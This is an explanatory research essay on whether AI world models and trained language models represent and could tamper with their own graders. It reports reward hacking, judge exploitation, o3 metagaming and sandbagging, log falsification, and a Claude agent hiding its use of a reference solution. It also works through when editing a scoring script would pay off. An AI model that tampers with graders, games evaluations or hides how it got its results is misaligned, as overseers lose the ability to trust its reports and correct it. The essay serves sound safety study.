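The reward predictor can use everything in the world model, but the world model's predictions cannot depend on the task or the reward predictor. Hafner and colleagues wanted only the agent's actions to influence the predicted future. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds are more likely to appear whenever the task is to find them.

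Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without any practice in the real game. Finding one takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 attempts of an hour each, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29 per cent. A good model of the game helped more on this task than broad general knowledge. A comparison agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more text and images, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent of attempts and found no diamonds.

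### Why a rollout can leave out the grader

Dreamer 4 does not compare rollouts before each action, as the planner in the calendar example does. It learns from them in advance, but it too depends on the predicted reward. In simplified form, that reward is

$$\hat{r}_t = R_\phi(s_t, q)$$

where $s_t$ is the imagined state, $q$ is the task, and $\phi$ stands for the numbers stored in the reward predictor $R$. The state describes a Minecraft landscape and what the player is carrying. It does not include $\phi$, or the program that recorded the diamonds. No action that the agent can imagine changes either of them, so the agent can dig through the whole imagined world without coming across its grader. This is the first grid world of Everitt and colleagues again, in which the program that computed the reward was outside the grid.

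The agent can still get an undeserved high score in imagination. Hafner and colleagues report that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. If the reward predictor scored a blurred stone as a diamond, the policy could learn to produce blurred stones. This would be model exploitation, which requires no knowledge of graders.

The grader could appear in the model's simulation if the agent works on a computer. Rivard and colleagues suggest simulated desktops as a safe place to train agents that use computers, and such a desktop could include a folder containing the scoring script. The agent could then imagine opening the script and changing it, but this would not raise the predicted reward if the reward predictor scored only the calendar.

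### The case for expecting more from video

Large video collections contain screen recordings, programming lessons and footage of data centres. A lesson on software testing may show an intervention, in which the teacher breaks a function on purpose, runs the tests and gets a failure, then undoes the change and gets a pass. With enough such lessons, a model might learn how changes to code affect test results, and the Minecraft results suggest that it would need few recorded key presses to use this knowledge. The terminal recordings that Zhuge and colleagues collected show how much material of this kind people publish.

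Video may also be a better source than text of information about some parts of a reward process, such as cameras, buttons and people. A model that predicts what a camera records after someone puts a hand over the lens has information that would help an agent tamper with a physical grader. This would matter for robots, because a robot in a real kitchen would be rated through a physical camera that it might be able to reach. In a Genie world, the video goes straight to the Gemini model that rates it.

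The evidence so far favours the sceptics on graders made of code. Wan2.1 could not draw a readable terminal before its extra training, and Genie 4 still has trouble with text. Footage of a data centre shows racks and lights but not what the machines compute. The question is more open for cameras and buttons, because the Genie models do best with visible objects and short chains of cause and effect.

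The more persuasive argument is that the newest systems don't rely on video alone. SIMA 2 is a Gemini model, and after training on games it scored only about 8 per cent lower on a coding test than the original Gemini model. An agent like this can have a lot of knowledge about scoring scripts even if the world it practises in contains none. Genie 4 receives plans and captions from Gemini models. If one of these described a robot swapping two cables and the scoreboard jumping to 100, Genie 4 might well draw it, as the terminal model drew the answers in its prompts. The rollout would then show successful tampering, but all the knowledge behind it would have come from the language model.

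Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a Genie-type model represents reward processes, and Google DeepMind reports none for Genie 4. A test could use a simple scene in which a robot drops balls into a box, a camera above the box counts them, and a lamp flashes with each count. The experimenter lets the scene run, covers the camera and has the robot drop another ball. The lamp should stay dark if the model represents how the counting works, but flash if the model has learned only that balls and flashes go together. Using a lamp avoids the model's trouble with text, and repeating the test with the Gemini models disconnected would show whether the video model itself represents the process. Success would still not demonstrate self-locating knowledge, because the camera counts the imagined robot's balls and has no connection to the reward of the agent using the model.

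## What models trained on text and code can simulate

Language models are much better candidates than video models for simulating a scoring script. A terminal displays text, which a language model can predict without having to draw legible letters. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of writing about commands, error messages and test results.

A *language world model* takes a record of what has happened so far and the agent's next action, and writes the observation that should follow. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, expresses this as

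$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ are the observations so far, $a_{\le t}$ are the actions, including the one under consideration, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation. $c$ is a written description of the environment, such as the programs it has installed, and $\theta$ are the model's weights. For the calendar agent, $c$ might list the files in the container. If the latest action is the command that runs the scoring script, the predicted observation is a prediction of what the script would print.

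The formula contains no reward. A planner has to get that from a separate reward predictor or read it off the predicted text.

### Early attempts

Reasoning via Planning (2023) used a language model as a world model for reasoning problems and searched over the steps the model predicted. WebDreamer (2024) applied a similar method to websites, so an agent could compare the predicted results of several clicks before making one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Internalizing the Future* that such simulators improve deliberation but take extra computation and may not match the agent that uses them.

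In one of the first careful tests, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how actions change the state of text games, and concluded that it was still unreliable. According to *RLVR-World* (2025), GPT-4 was right 74 per cent of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 52 per cent when it changed something. A much smaller model trained for the task rivalled GPT-4's overall score but was less accurate when the action changed something.

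GPT-4 is long out of date, but the distinction between predicting what stays the same and predicting what changes still matters. A simulator can score well on average by predicting that nothing changes, so its average score may not show how well it predicts the effects of tampering, which involves changing something.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026 the Qwen team released a language world model for seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering, web search, web browsing, Android phones, desktop operating systems, and tool calls through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI agents to other software. For the three environments with graphical screens, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the screen.

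The team collected more than 10 million interaction trajectories, which are records of actions and the observations that followed. Most came from agents working in real containers and virtual machines that the team had set up for the purpose. Others came from public recordings of terminal sessions and from logs of the company's own agents. Training had three stages:

1. **Continued pretraining.** The model learned to predict observations from trajectories, and also read specialist text on subjects such as cybersecurity, law and medicine. The team reduced the weight of boilerplate, such as tools that merely echo their input.
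2. **Finetuning.** About 7,000 examples taught the model to reason in writing before predicting.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** A language model judged each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. For some of the data, a program also checked whether the prediction was exactly right.

In the third stage, a judge graded the world model's own predictions, and the model learned to exploit the judge. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" because the judge gave these higher marks. The team countered this with the program's checks and stricter rules for the judge. A simulator that kept doing this would be bad for planning, since it would predict success too often for every plan, including a plan to edit a script.

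To measure accuracy, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions taken from the work of strong agents on existing benchmarks. A judge compares each prediction with what really happened and scores it on the same five qualities, which the team averages and converts to a scale from 0 to 100. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models scored as follows:

| Environment | Qwen-AgentWorld | Best model without this training |
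|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 68 | 66 |
| Tool calls (MCP) | 68 | 70 |
| Desktop | 68 | 70 |
| Android | 60 | 62 |
| Terminal | 58 | 59 |
| Web browsing | 51 | 55 |
| Web search | 38 | 37 |

The Qwen model specially trained as a simulator averaged 58.7 overall, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The training helped, because the same model scored 54.7 without it. But general-purpose models did nearly as well, so an agent does not need a specially trained simulator to have this kind of knowledge. OpenAI and others have since released stronger models.

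The judge requires an exact match for file contents and calculation results but accepts any plausible timestamp, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58 per cent of the predictions were right. Across all the models, format and consistency were the strongest qualities and factual accuracy the weakest. These strengths are fairly well suited to planning tampering, because a model predicting the result of its own edit mostly has to stay consistent with an action already in the record. Predicting the contents of a file that nobody has opened requires facts the model may not have.

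Some of the knowledge also transfers between environments. In a separate experiment, the Qwen team gave a smaller model the third stage of training on terminal data alone. Its terminal score rose from 33 to 47, and its score on software engineering, which it had not trained on, rose from 52 to nearly 64. Part of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly, since the training reward and the test used the same five qualities. Still, the model's written reasoning sometimes tracks how a system works. In one case, the model had to predict the output of a command that requests data from a local server and passes it to a formatting program. It reasoned that the server had never started because its software was missing, so the request would silently return nothing and cause the formatting program to fail with a particular error.

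### Training agents inside the simulator

The simulator is also accurate enough to train agents. The Qwen team used it to create 4,000 environments of a kind it had not been trained on, modelled on the everyday digital chores people give the open-source agent OpenClaw. Training in these environments raised an agent's scores on two tests of such work from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the agent improved little on the first test and not at all on the second.

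Practicing tool calls in a plain simulation barely helped the agent on one test and slightly hurt it on another. When the simulator had detailed instructions, including the hidden state of the environment, errors to introduce, and the final state that would count as success, practice raised the agent's score on MCPMark, a test of multi-step tool use, from 21.5 to 33.8. For web search, the simulator invented fictional worlds so that the agent could not answer from memory. An agent trained this way scored 50.3 on a real search test, compared with 45.6 for one trained with a live search engine.

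The instructions for tool calls put information about the success conditions into the world model's prompt. A world model can therefore have specific knowledge of what a task requires without having learned it in pretraining, because a developer found that including this information improved the simulation.

The Qwen team also tried using one model as both simulator and agent. After training only to predict observations, the model solved 40 per cent of the tasks on a terminal benchmark, up from 33 per cent. When it predicted an action's effect in its reasoning, it was right 78 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent. In one task, setting up a mailing list, the mail server kept rejecting messages. The original model predicted that new routing rules would fix this and ran out of time trying variations. The retrained model predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before it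 checked the routing rules, so it changed the list of recipients and solved the task.

This action-conditional knowledge affects what an agent does, and it isn't specific to mail servers. But an agent's written predictions aren't always useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write out an imagined future before acting. They found that if this training came only at the end, the model learned the format of a forecast but not how to make one, so it produced plausible text that was weakly grounded or misleading. They addressed this by adding forecasts to a much larger body of training data at an earlier stage.

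### Learning what code does when it runs

Most code in a pretraining corpus comes with no record of what happened when it ran. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, an attempt to supply that record. Meta pretrained a 32-billion-parameter model on general text and code, then continued training it on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the data came from two new sources.

The first consists of traces of Python programs. Meta ran more than 120 million functions and recorded the local variables after each line, so that the model could learn how each line changes them. The finished model scored 94.3 per cent on CruxEval, a test in which a model predicts the exact output of a short function. But the traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as writing to a file, so they would not teach the model what an edit to a scoring script on disk does.

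The second source, 3 million trajectories of an agent running commands and editing files in real software projects, fills much of this gap. In nearly half of them, Meta had deliberately broken a function, for example by swapping two variables, and checked that this made tests fail. The agent then ran the tests and tried to repair the function. The trajectories therefore include many interventions on code and their effects on test results. Meta kept the failed attempts too, because the aim was to learn how the environment behaves.

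In all these tasks, though, the agent was supposed to repair the code to pass a fixed set of tests. Some agents may have altered the tests anyway, but *CWM* does not count such cases. The training data therefore contain a lot of evidence about how code affects test results, but an unknown amount about what happens when someone changes the tests.

### Predicting the results of training runs

People also use code to train AI systems, and they write about training at length. If a language model can predict how a training run will turn out, it has some usable knowledge of training, the process in which most agents receive their rewards.

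*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time did no better than guessing when asked which of two research ideas would work better, even with help from a system that looked up papers. Models with suitable training did better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on this kind of comparison matched or beat the leading general-purpose ones.

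In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with real experiments. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, each describing a change to a training or inference setup and its effect on a score. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it had not seen. They compared the predicted and real rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the five settings in their main test, the correlation averaged 0.51 when the model had only a description of the setting, and 0.77 when it could also read records of earlier experiments there.

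General knowledge explains the first of these numbers. In one example, the proposed change was a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018. But this setup already used Muon. The language model, without any experimental records, predicted a loss of 0.035, and the measured loss was 0.036.

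The setting closest to this topic was reinforcement learning for programming, in which a model practises writing code and earns rewards for it. The model was moderately good at predicting how changes to the training setup would affect a later programming test, with a correlation of 0.48 without records and 0.62 with 34 of them. Reading relevant records helped much more than extra reasoning. In another setting, increasing the reasoning effort from low to the maximum raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

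Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) made finer predictions in *MLE-World* by finetuning a small Qwen model on nearly 500,000 programs that agents had written for machine-learning competitions, and the output of each. More than half of the programs had crashed. Given new programs for the same competitions, the finetuned model predicted the terminal output correctly 78 per cent of the time, according to a judge, compared with 41 per cent for a much larger model without this training. The finetuned model also predicted the score that a program would compute for itself to within 5 per cent in 78 per cent of cases, although guessing the usual score for that competition would have worked in 55 per cent. On three competitions absent from its training, its accuracy on terminal output fell to 53 per cent.

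The model predicted every crash caused by a syntax error, which can be found by reading the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because it had to estimate their running time from the size of the model and data they used.

### When the prediction becomes the reward

Developers already use such predictions in place of real results when they train agents. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that this made training three to four times faster, with corrections for the world model's bias and noise.

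*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LM2LM, a method that trains one language model to propose improvements to others. Testing every proposal would have required tens of thousands of training runs, so GPT-6 Sol instead predicts the improvement from the proposal and a set of real experimental records. The reward is this prediction, with some adjustments. After this training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, as measured by real training runs.

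Lin and colleagues also tested the predictor on pairs of proposals for the same task, counting how often it ranked the better one higher. With 100 fixed records, its accuracy started at 72 per cent. As training went on, the proposals shifted towards those that the predictor overrated, and accuracy fell to 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. One change to an optimiser had a predicted benefit of about 1 on their scale, but its real effect was −1.46. That change went from 30 to 79 per cent of the proposals for that family of models.

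This was a clear case of model exploitation. The remedy was to periodically run some of the most highly rated proposals for real and add the results to the records. Accuracy then stayed between 61 and 69 per cent, and the bad optimiser change fell to 8 per cent of proposals.

### Simulating the calendar agent's three plans

A language world model has to get different things right for each of the calendar agent's three plans.

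| Plan | What the model has to predict | Closest measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | What the repaired program gives for four dates, and whether all four match | *CWM*: 94 per cent on the output of short functions |
| Satisfy the tests | That the program returns the stored answers and that these match | The same ability, on an easier case |
| Change the scoring script | That the edit stays in place, and that the next run uses the new script and prints 1 | *Qwen-AgentWorld*: 68 out of 100 on software engineering, 58 on terminals |

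As with a video model, the repair is harder to simulate than the edit to the script. If the model predicts each test correctly 94.3 per cent of the time, as on CruxEval, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 79 per cent of the time. In reality the errors would tend to occur together, because all four tests depend on the same leap-year rule, but a single mistake about that rule could still reverse the predicted verdict.

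*SWE-World* measured directly, on real software, how well reward models predict whether an agent's repair will pass the tests. The larger model was right in 77 per cent of cases. The other published error rates suggest that about 55 per cent of the repairs passed, so always predicting a pass would have been right that often. The model also had considerable help, because its input included the tests and a correct repair that the agent could not see.

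The model can predict the result of the plan that stores the answers without doing the calendar calculations. The tests contain the expected weekdays, and once the model has read them, it can easily predict the output of a program that returns fixed values.

Programmers often edit scripts and rerun them, and training data contain many examples of files that behave differently after an edit. General knowledge is therefore probably enough for a model to predict most of what happens when the script is edited and rerun, even if the model has never encountered that script.

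Some systems make the world model's task even easier. *SWE-World* executes file edits in a simple sandbox instead of simulating them, because a simulator that invented file contents could badly mislead the agent. In such a system, the sandbox would contain the exact text of the edited script, and the world model would only have to predict the result of running it.

Less common details of the setup could still make the prediction wrong. The file might be write-protected, or the container might restore it before each run. A model would need specific knowledge of this setup to foresee either.

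### From a printed score to a reward

Even if the model correctly predicts that the edited script prints 1, the agent's reward for the edit depends on whether the training system uses that output, which the available evidence does not cover.

*MLE-World* predicts the score that an agent's own program calculates and prints, but the competition's final grade comes from a hidden test set, so the two can easily differ. An agent could write a program that trains nothing and just prints an excellent score, and an accurate world model would predict that output. A planner that treated the printed score as the reward would prefer this program, although its hidden grade would be terrible. Ko and colleagues reduce some of the risk of wrong predictions by actually running any candidate with a new best predicted score, but running this program would only confirm the prediction.

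In *SWE-World*, the reward model receives the official tests even if the agent has changed the copies in its workspace. The reward model should therefore predict that editing a scoring script there won't affect the official result. *SWE-World* does not report testing this, but it does report that an agent trained with a weaker version of the reward model, which did not reason in writing, soon began submitting short, invalid repairs that the model wrongly marked as passing.

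The studies of training runs did not test tampering either. Lin and colleagues let the proposing model change the architecture, training objective and optimiser, but kept the evaluation fixed. Wang and colleagues likewise measured each change under its setting's evaluation rules. These experiments show that language models can estimate $P(R_G \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ when $a$ changes how a model learns, but they provide no accuracy figures for changes to the grader $G$.

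LM2LM also shows that a model can predict a score well without self-locating knowledge. GPT-6 Sol's prediction becomes another model's reward, but GPT-6 Sol needs only the task, the proposal and the records to make it. It could predict just as well without information about what happens to its answer.

There are two partial exceptions. The Qwen team examined their simulator's written reasoning and found that some of its corrections to its own drafts concerned the evaluator's criteria. But that evaluator scores the simulator's predictions and does not determine the reward of an agent that uses the simulator. Zhang and colleagues' model comes closer. Before acting, it states how likely its plan is to succeed, and training rewards it when this estimate matches the final verdict on its own answer. This ties the estimate to the agent's own grader, but the model doesn't need to identify that grader.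 The tasks were web search and mathematics, where a model can learn that correct answers succeed without representing the program that checks them.

Evidence of self-locating knowledge would require a test like the one described earlier, in which the container holds two scripts and the experimenter changes only the information about which one scores the agent. None of these studies appears to include such a test.

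## Whether trained language models represent their own graders

Models that act during reinforcement learning are a better place than simulators to look for self-locating knowledge, because a grader scores what they do, and a model that keeps track of the grader may get more reward. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in the text these models write while working and in their activations as they write it.

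### Applying facts from training to the current situation

*Out-of-context reasoning* means recalling something learned in training and using it where it is relevant. An agent needs it to apply generic knowledge about graders to its own situation when the prompt doesn't supply the facts. Berglund and colleagues tested this with Pangolin and their other invented chatbots. In a harder version, the training documents also named the fictitious company behind each chatbot, and the prompt mentioned only the company, so the model had to combine two facts. It succeeded less often. A coding agent has to make a similar connection if it comes across a script in its container and has read in training that scripts of that kind score agents.

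Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) built the Situational Awareness Dataset to measure what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its roughly 13,000 questions test whether a model can, for example, recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or judge whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models they tried did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below human level on some tasks. Chat models outscored the purely pretrained models they came from, but not on general knowledge. Training after pretraining therefore seemed to add something specific about the model's own situation.

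Those models are long out of date. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether newer models could tell records of real use from artificial versions of the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for its predecessor. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, acknowledges that recent models can easily distinguish many of Anthropic's tests from at least some kinds of real use.

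The card also contains an example of out-of-context reasoning about a grader. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a puzzle about rational choice. The model correctly identified the 2017 paper the puzzle came from, recalled which answer the paper defends, and wrote that this was the expected answer. But Anthropic was recording which theory of choice the model favoured, so there was no grader and no expected answer.

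Models don't always use what they have learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about what graders reward, a method called synthetic document finetuning. In early experiments, the models stated the new facts when asked directly but often failed to use them in coding tasks. Changes to the training mixture helped, but recall remained low in some settings.

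### What o3 wrote about its graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) is the most detailed study of a model's written reasoning about graders. It studies o3, an OpenAI model, and defines *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Such reasoning counts as metagaming whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use, and whether or not the model is right. If the scenario describes all the oversight, reasoning about it doesn't count.

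The study examined checkpoints, or saved versions, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training. An automated monitor read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting, and flagged metagaming. The main measure is the share of attempts flagged.

Metagaming increased during this training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted how often the model reasoned specifically about being in an alignment test. This rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of attempts on the alignment tests, although the model had not trained on such tests. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the metagaming there did not come from the model mistaking them for alignment tests.

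Two of their scenarios show what the reasoning was like. The Impossible Coding Task gives the agent a software problem that has no solution and tests whether it falsely claims to have solved it. A late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. In Log Falsification, the instructions push the agent to record false readings. There the checkpoint speculated that a language model might score how believable its answer was, or that a program might look for certain keywords.

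Højmark and colleagues found that the checkpoints sometimes acted on such ideas by searching the environment for a grader they assumed was there. Early and late checkpoints did this in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to bring out the behaviour. An agent that searches for its grader knows that graders exist in general, but doesn't yet know where its own is.

In Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. In another scenario, the model answered test questions after learning that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, the increase disappeared. The model was told it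 was being tested in both versions, but only the original gave it a reason to do badly on purpose.

Metagaming was rare in some settings. According to later discussion of the study, these included very simple Python exercises, single questions about AI research in a chat, and tasks in which the user had explicitly permitted an alarming action such as deleting a folder. OpenAI also checked samples of real use, where reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of conversations with its internal coding agent and about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies.

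The released version of o3 had been through further training, including safety training. This changed the rate of metagaming very differently from one scenario to another:

| Scenario | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In Log Falsification, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

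They also report that successful reward hacking remained very rare across o3's training environments over the period they studied, so the model wrote more about graders without exploiting them much more often. Some newer OpenAI models have shown the same rise in metagaming.

### The dispute over the transcripts

Critics of the study object that nothing in a prompt marks where the task's scenario ends. Two developers may write nearly the same coding task, one without thinking about how to grade it and the other expecting the model to consider hidden tests, because anticipating them is part of doing the job well. Whether reasoning about hidden tests counts as metagaming then depends on what the developer intended, which the model cannot observe.

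The criticism centres on a published transcript in which a late o3 checkpoint answers a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The model must say whether a given piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The checkpoint tries to work out who would ask such a question and which dataset it came from, then answers incorrectly. Critics point out that nobody could answer the question without such reasoning, and that its wording is ambiguous.

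The reply is that this transcript was included to show how hard some of the reasoning is to classify, not as a typical example. In clearer cases, the model considers whether someone would catch it breaking a rule, even though the task doesn't mention monitoring. For instance, a checkpoint that had been told not to use code for its calculations noted that its developers might inspect the conversation and see that it had used code. The study also states that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

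The critics are right that the category is loose, but this matters less for a planning agent than for judging a model's character. A prediction that hidden tests will run is information about the reward process whether or not the developer minds the model having it. A bigger problem is that the count also includes remarks about other things, such as a monitor that might log the model's actions, so the figures overstate how often o3 wrote about its reward in particular.

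A related objection is that a grader can shape a model's behaviour without the model representing the grader. Suppose a judge in training gave higher marks to answers in which the model says it is being honest. The model might acquire the habit and keep it even with a user who has said how annoying it is. An agent pursuing the judge's approval would be more flexible. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction, calling a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether such a representation underlies a habit.

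### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues relate that early versions of Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader checked. A monitor that reads the model's activations also found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. The monitor is imperfect, so the true rate may differ, and the grader need not have influenced what the model did in those episodes.

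The June card for Mythos 5 goes much further, describing experiments that Anthropic ran on another version of the model, which differs from the released one in ways that could change the results. The experiments cover only coding environments, which Anthropic had sorted by the risk of "grader hacking", where the model exploits a grader that is itself a language model.

The main tool was a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns a model's activations into a short text description. Anthropic took the activations at 50 random points in the text the model wrote in each episode and generated a description for each. A language model then checked the descriptions for signs of grader awareness. If it found any, Claude compared them with the transcript and classified the awareness as *nominal*, such as noting that a grader exists, or *exploitative*, such as working out how the grader would interpret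 an action. Both kinds were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost nowhere else. The model's visible text usually gave no hint of either.

Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent things, so Anthropic checked the results with simpler probes. To build one, they recorded the model's activations on two short prompts, one about an assistant writing code and the other about an assistant writing code that a grader would score. The difference between them gives a direction in the space of activations:

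$$v = h_{\text{graded}} - h_{\text{plain}}$$

They then measured how closely the model's activation $h_t$ at a point $t$ in an episode lines up with this direction, after subtracting the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$s_t = \cos\left(h_t - \bar{h},\; v\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones, but this alone is weak evidence, since the environments differ in many ways and the probe might respond to the wording of their prompts. Within the high-risk environments, scores were also higher in the episodes that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware, which is harder to explain by differences between environments.

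Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, and found no usable feature for grader awareness. Three measures of a related quantity, awareness of being evaluated, agreed only weakly with one another. The percentages from any single method are therefore not very reliable, though the direction of the results is more reliable.

Grader awareness increased over training in the high-risk environments. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. A monitor of the written reasoning also showed an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did.

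One episode shows that a model's internal reasoning can differ from what it writes. A coding agent found the finished reference solution in the project's version history and used it, which no rule forbade. Its report to the user mentioned neither the solution nor the history. Its visible reasoning justified the choice as sensible engineering, but the autoencoder described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice rather than "matching the grader". This was reward hacking through a loophole, since the agent did not tamper with the grader.

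### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the representation

To test whether grader awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic weakened it by steering the model's activations away from directions like $v$ while the model worked. The steering was light enough that the quality of the text hardly suffered. They counted how often the model showed three habits that graders seemed to encourage: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

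All three became less common, and the model's reward for behaviour in these environments fell. It fell most with the direction built from a prompt about using a style that exploits a language-model judge. The solutions and their implementation mostly did not change.

This is stronger evidence than a probe can give. It also suggests that the model represented something true about its graders, since suppressing a mistaken idea of what they reward would probably not have lowered the reward.

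The reward could also fall for another reason. The internet contains plenty of discussion about the style that language-model judges reward, so a model may associate that style with the phrase "exploits its LLM judge". Steering away from the phrase could then lower the reward by suppressing the style directly, without changing any representation of the judge that is scoring this model now.

In another experiment, Anthropic edited some training prompts to look more like real use. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also trigger the habits.

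Grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside the company. So the model represents a grader mainly where there is one, as expected if it has self-locating knowledge. However, training environments and real projects differ in many other ways, so being confident in this explanation would require changing only the evidence about the grader while keeping the task the same.

Anthropic did not find that suppressing grader awareness made the model much more misaligned. It did not test whether strengthening the representation would increase cheating. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 has no separate section on grader awareness, which makes it hard to compare that model with Mythos 5.

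### What pretraining supplied and what reinforcement learning added

Separating the two cleanly would require the same measurements on a model that had only been pretrained, and neither study reports them. But the results still allow some inferences.

o3's ideas about graders probably came mostly from pretraining. A reward is a number that contains no description of the program that computed it. When o3 speculated about keyword checks, hidden tests and language-model judges, it used concepts that people have written about at length. It could also have encountered some of them in training environments that contained readable test files. But it also reasoned about alignment tests, which it hadn't trained on, so experience of the particular environment cannot be the whole explanation.

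Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how often the model used these ideas. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that o3 became no better at telling real records from test records when asked afterwards, even as its spontaneous reasoning about alignment tests increased tenfold. They suggest that o3 had become more inclined to raise the subject rather than more able to tell the difference.

The standard method of reinforcement learning for language models explains how this can happen even if nobody rewards metagaming. In simplified form, each update to the model's weights $\theta$ is

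$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $z$ is the written reasoning, $a$ is the action, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward for that task. The model assigns probability $\pi_\theta$ to this reasoning and action, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to change the weights to increase that probability. If the attempt did better than average, the update makes all of its reasoning and actions more likely, including any thoughts about hidden tests. Such thoughts will therefore become more common if they help the model pass those tests.

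The formula also shows why the starting point matters. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only reasoning that the model produces, so if the model never wrote about graders, there would be no such reasoning to strengthen. Pretraining makes this reasoning at least occasionally likely.

Reinforcement learning can give a model new information as well as make its existing behaviors more frequent. Mythos 5 seems to have learned its habit of announcing that it had followed instructions from particular judges. A general corpus would contain little about what those judges preferred, at least before anyone had written about them.

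That last condition may not hold for long. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, and the metagaming study appeared in March. Training data this recent could include descriptions of o3's graders, the words o3 used for them, and the methods researchers used to detect its reasoning. As companies publish more about how they train and test models, models can learn from pretraining more of what earlier ones could learn only by being graded.

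### Right that there is a grader, wrong about which

A model can be certain that something is grading it and still have the wrong idea of what that is. For a planner, such uncertainty enters the predicted reward. If the model considers several possible graders $G_1, G_2, \ldots$, then its best prediction for an action $a$ is

$$\hat{r}(a) = \sum_i P(G_i)\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{G_i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\right]$$

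where $P(G_i)$ is the probability it gives to each candidate and the second factor is the average reward that the candidate would give after that action.

Suppose the calendar agent's model assigns probability 1 to the agent being graded, with probability $p$ that the grader is the script in the container and $1-p$ that it is a clean copy on another machine, with fresh dates to test. Using the earlier invented numbers, editing the script scores 0.97 in the first case and 0 in the second, or $0.97p$ on average. The repair scores 0.58 in both cases, so editing has the higher average score only if $p$ is above about 0.6. Being aware of the grader can therefore make an agent more honest if its model predicts that the real grader is probably out of reach.

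A model that overestimates $p$ will choose an edit that doesn't improve its real score, and one that underestimates $p$ will miss an edit that would have worked.

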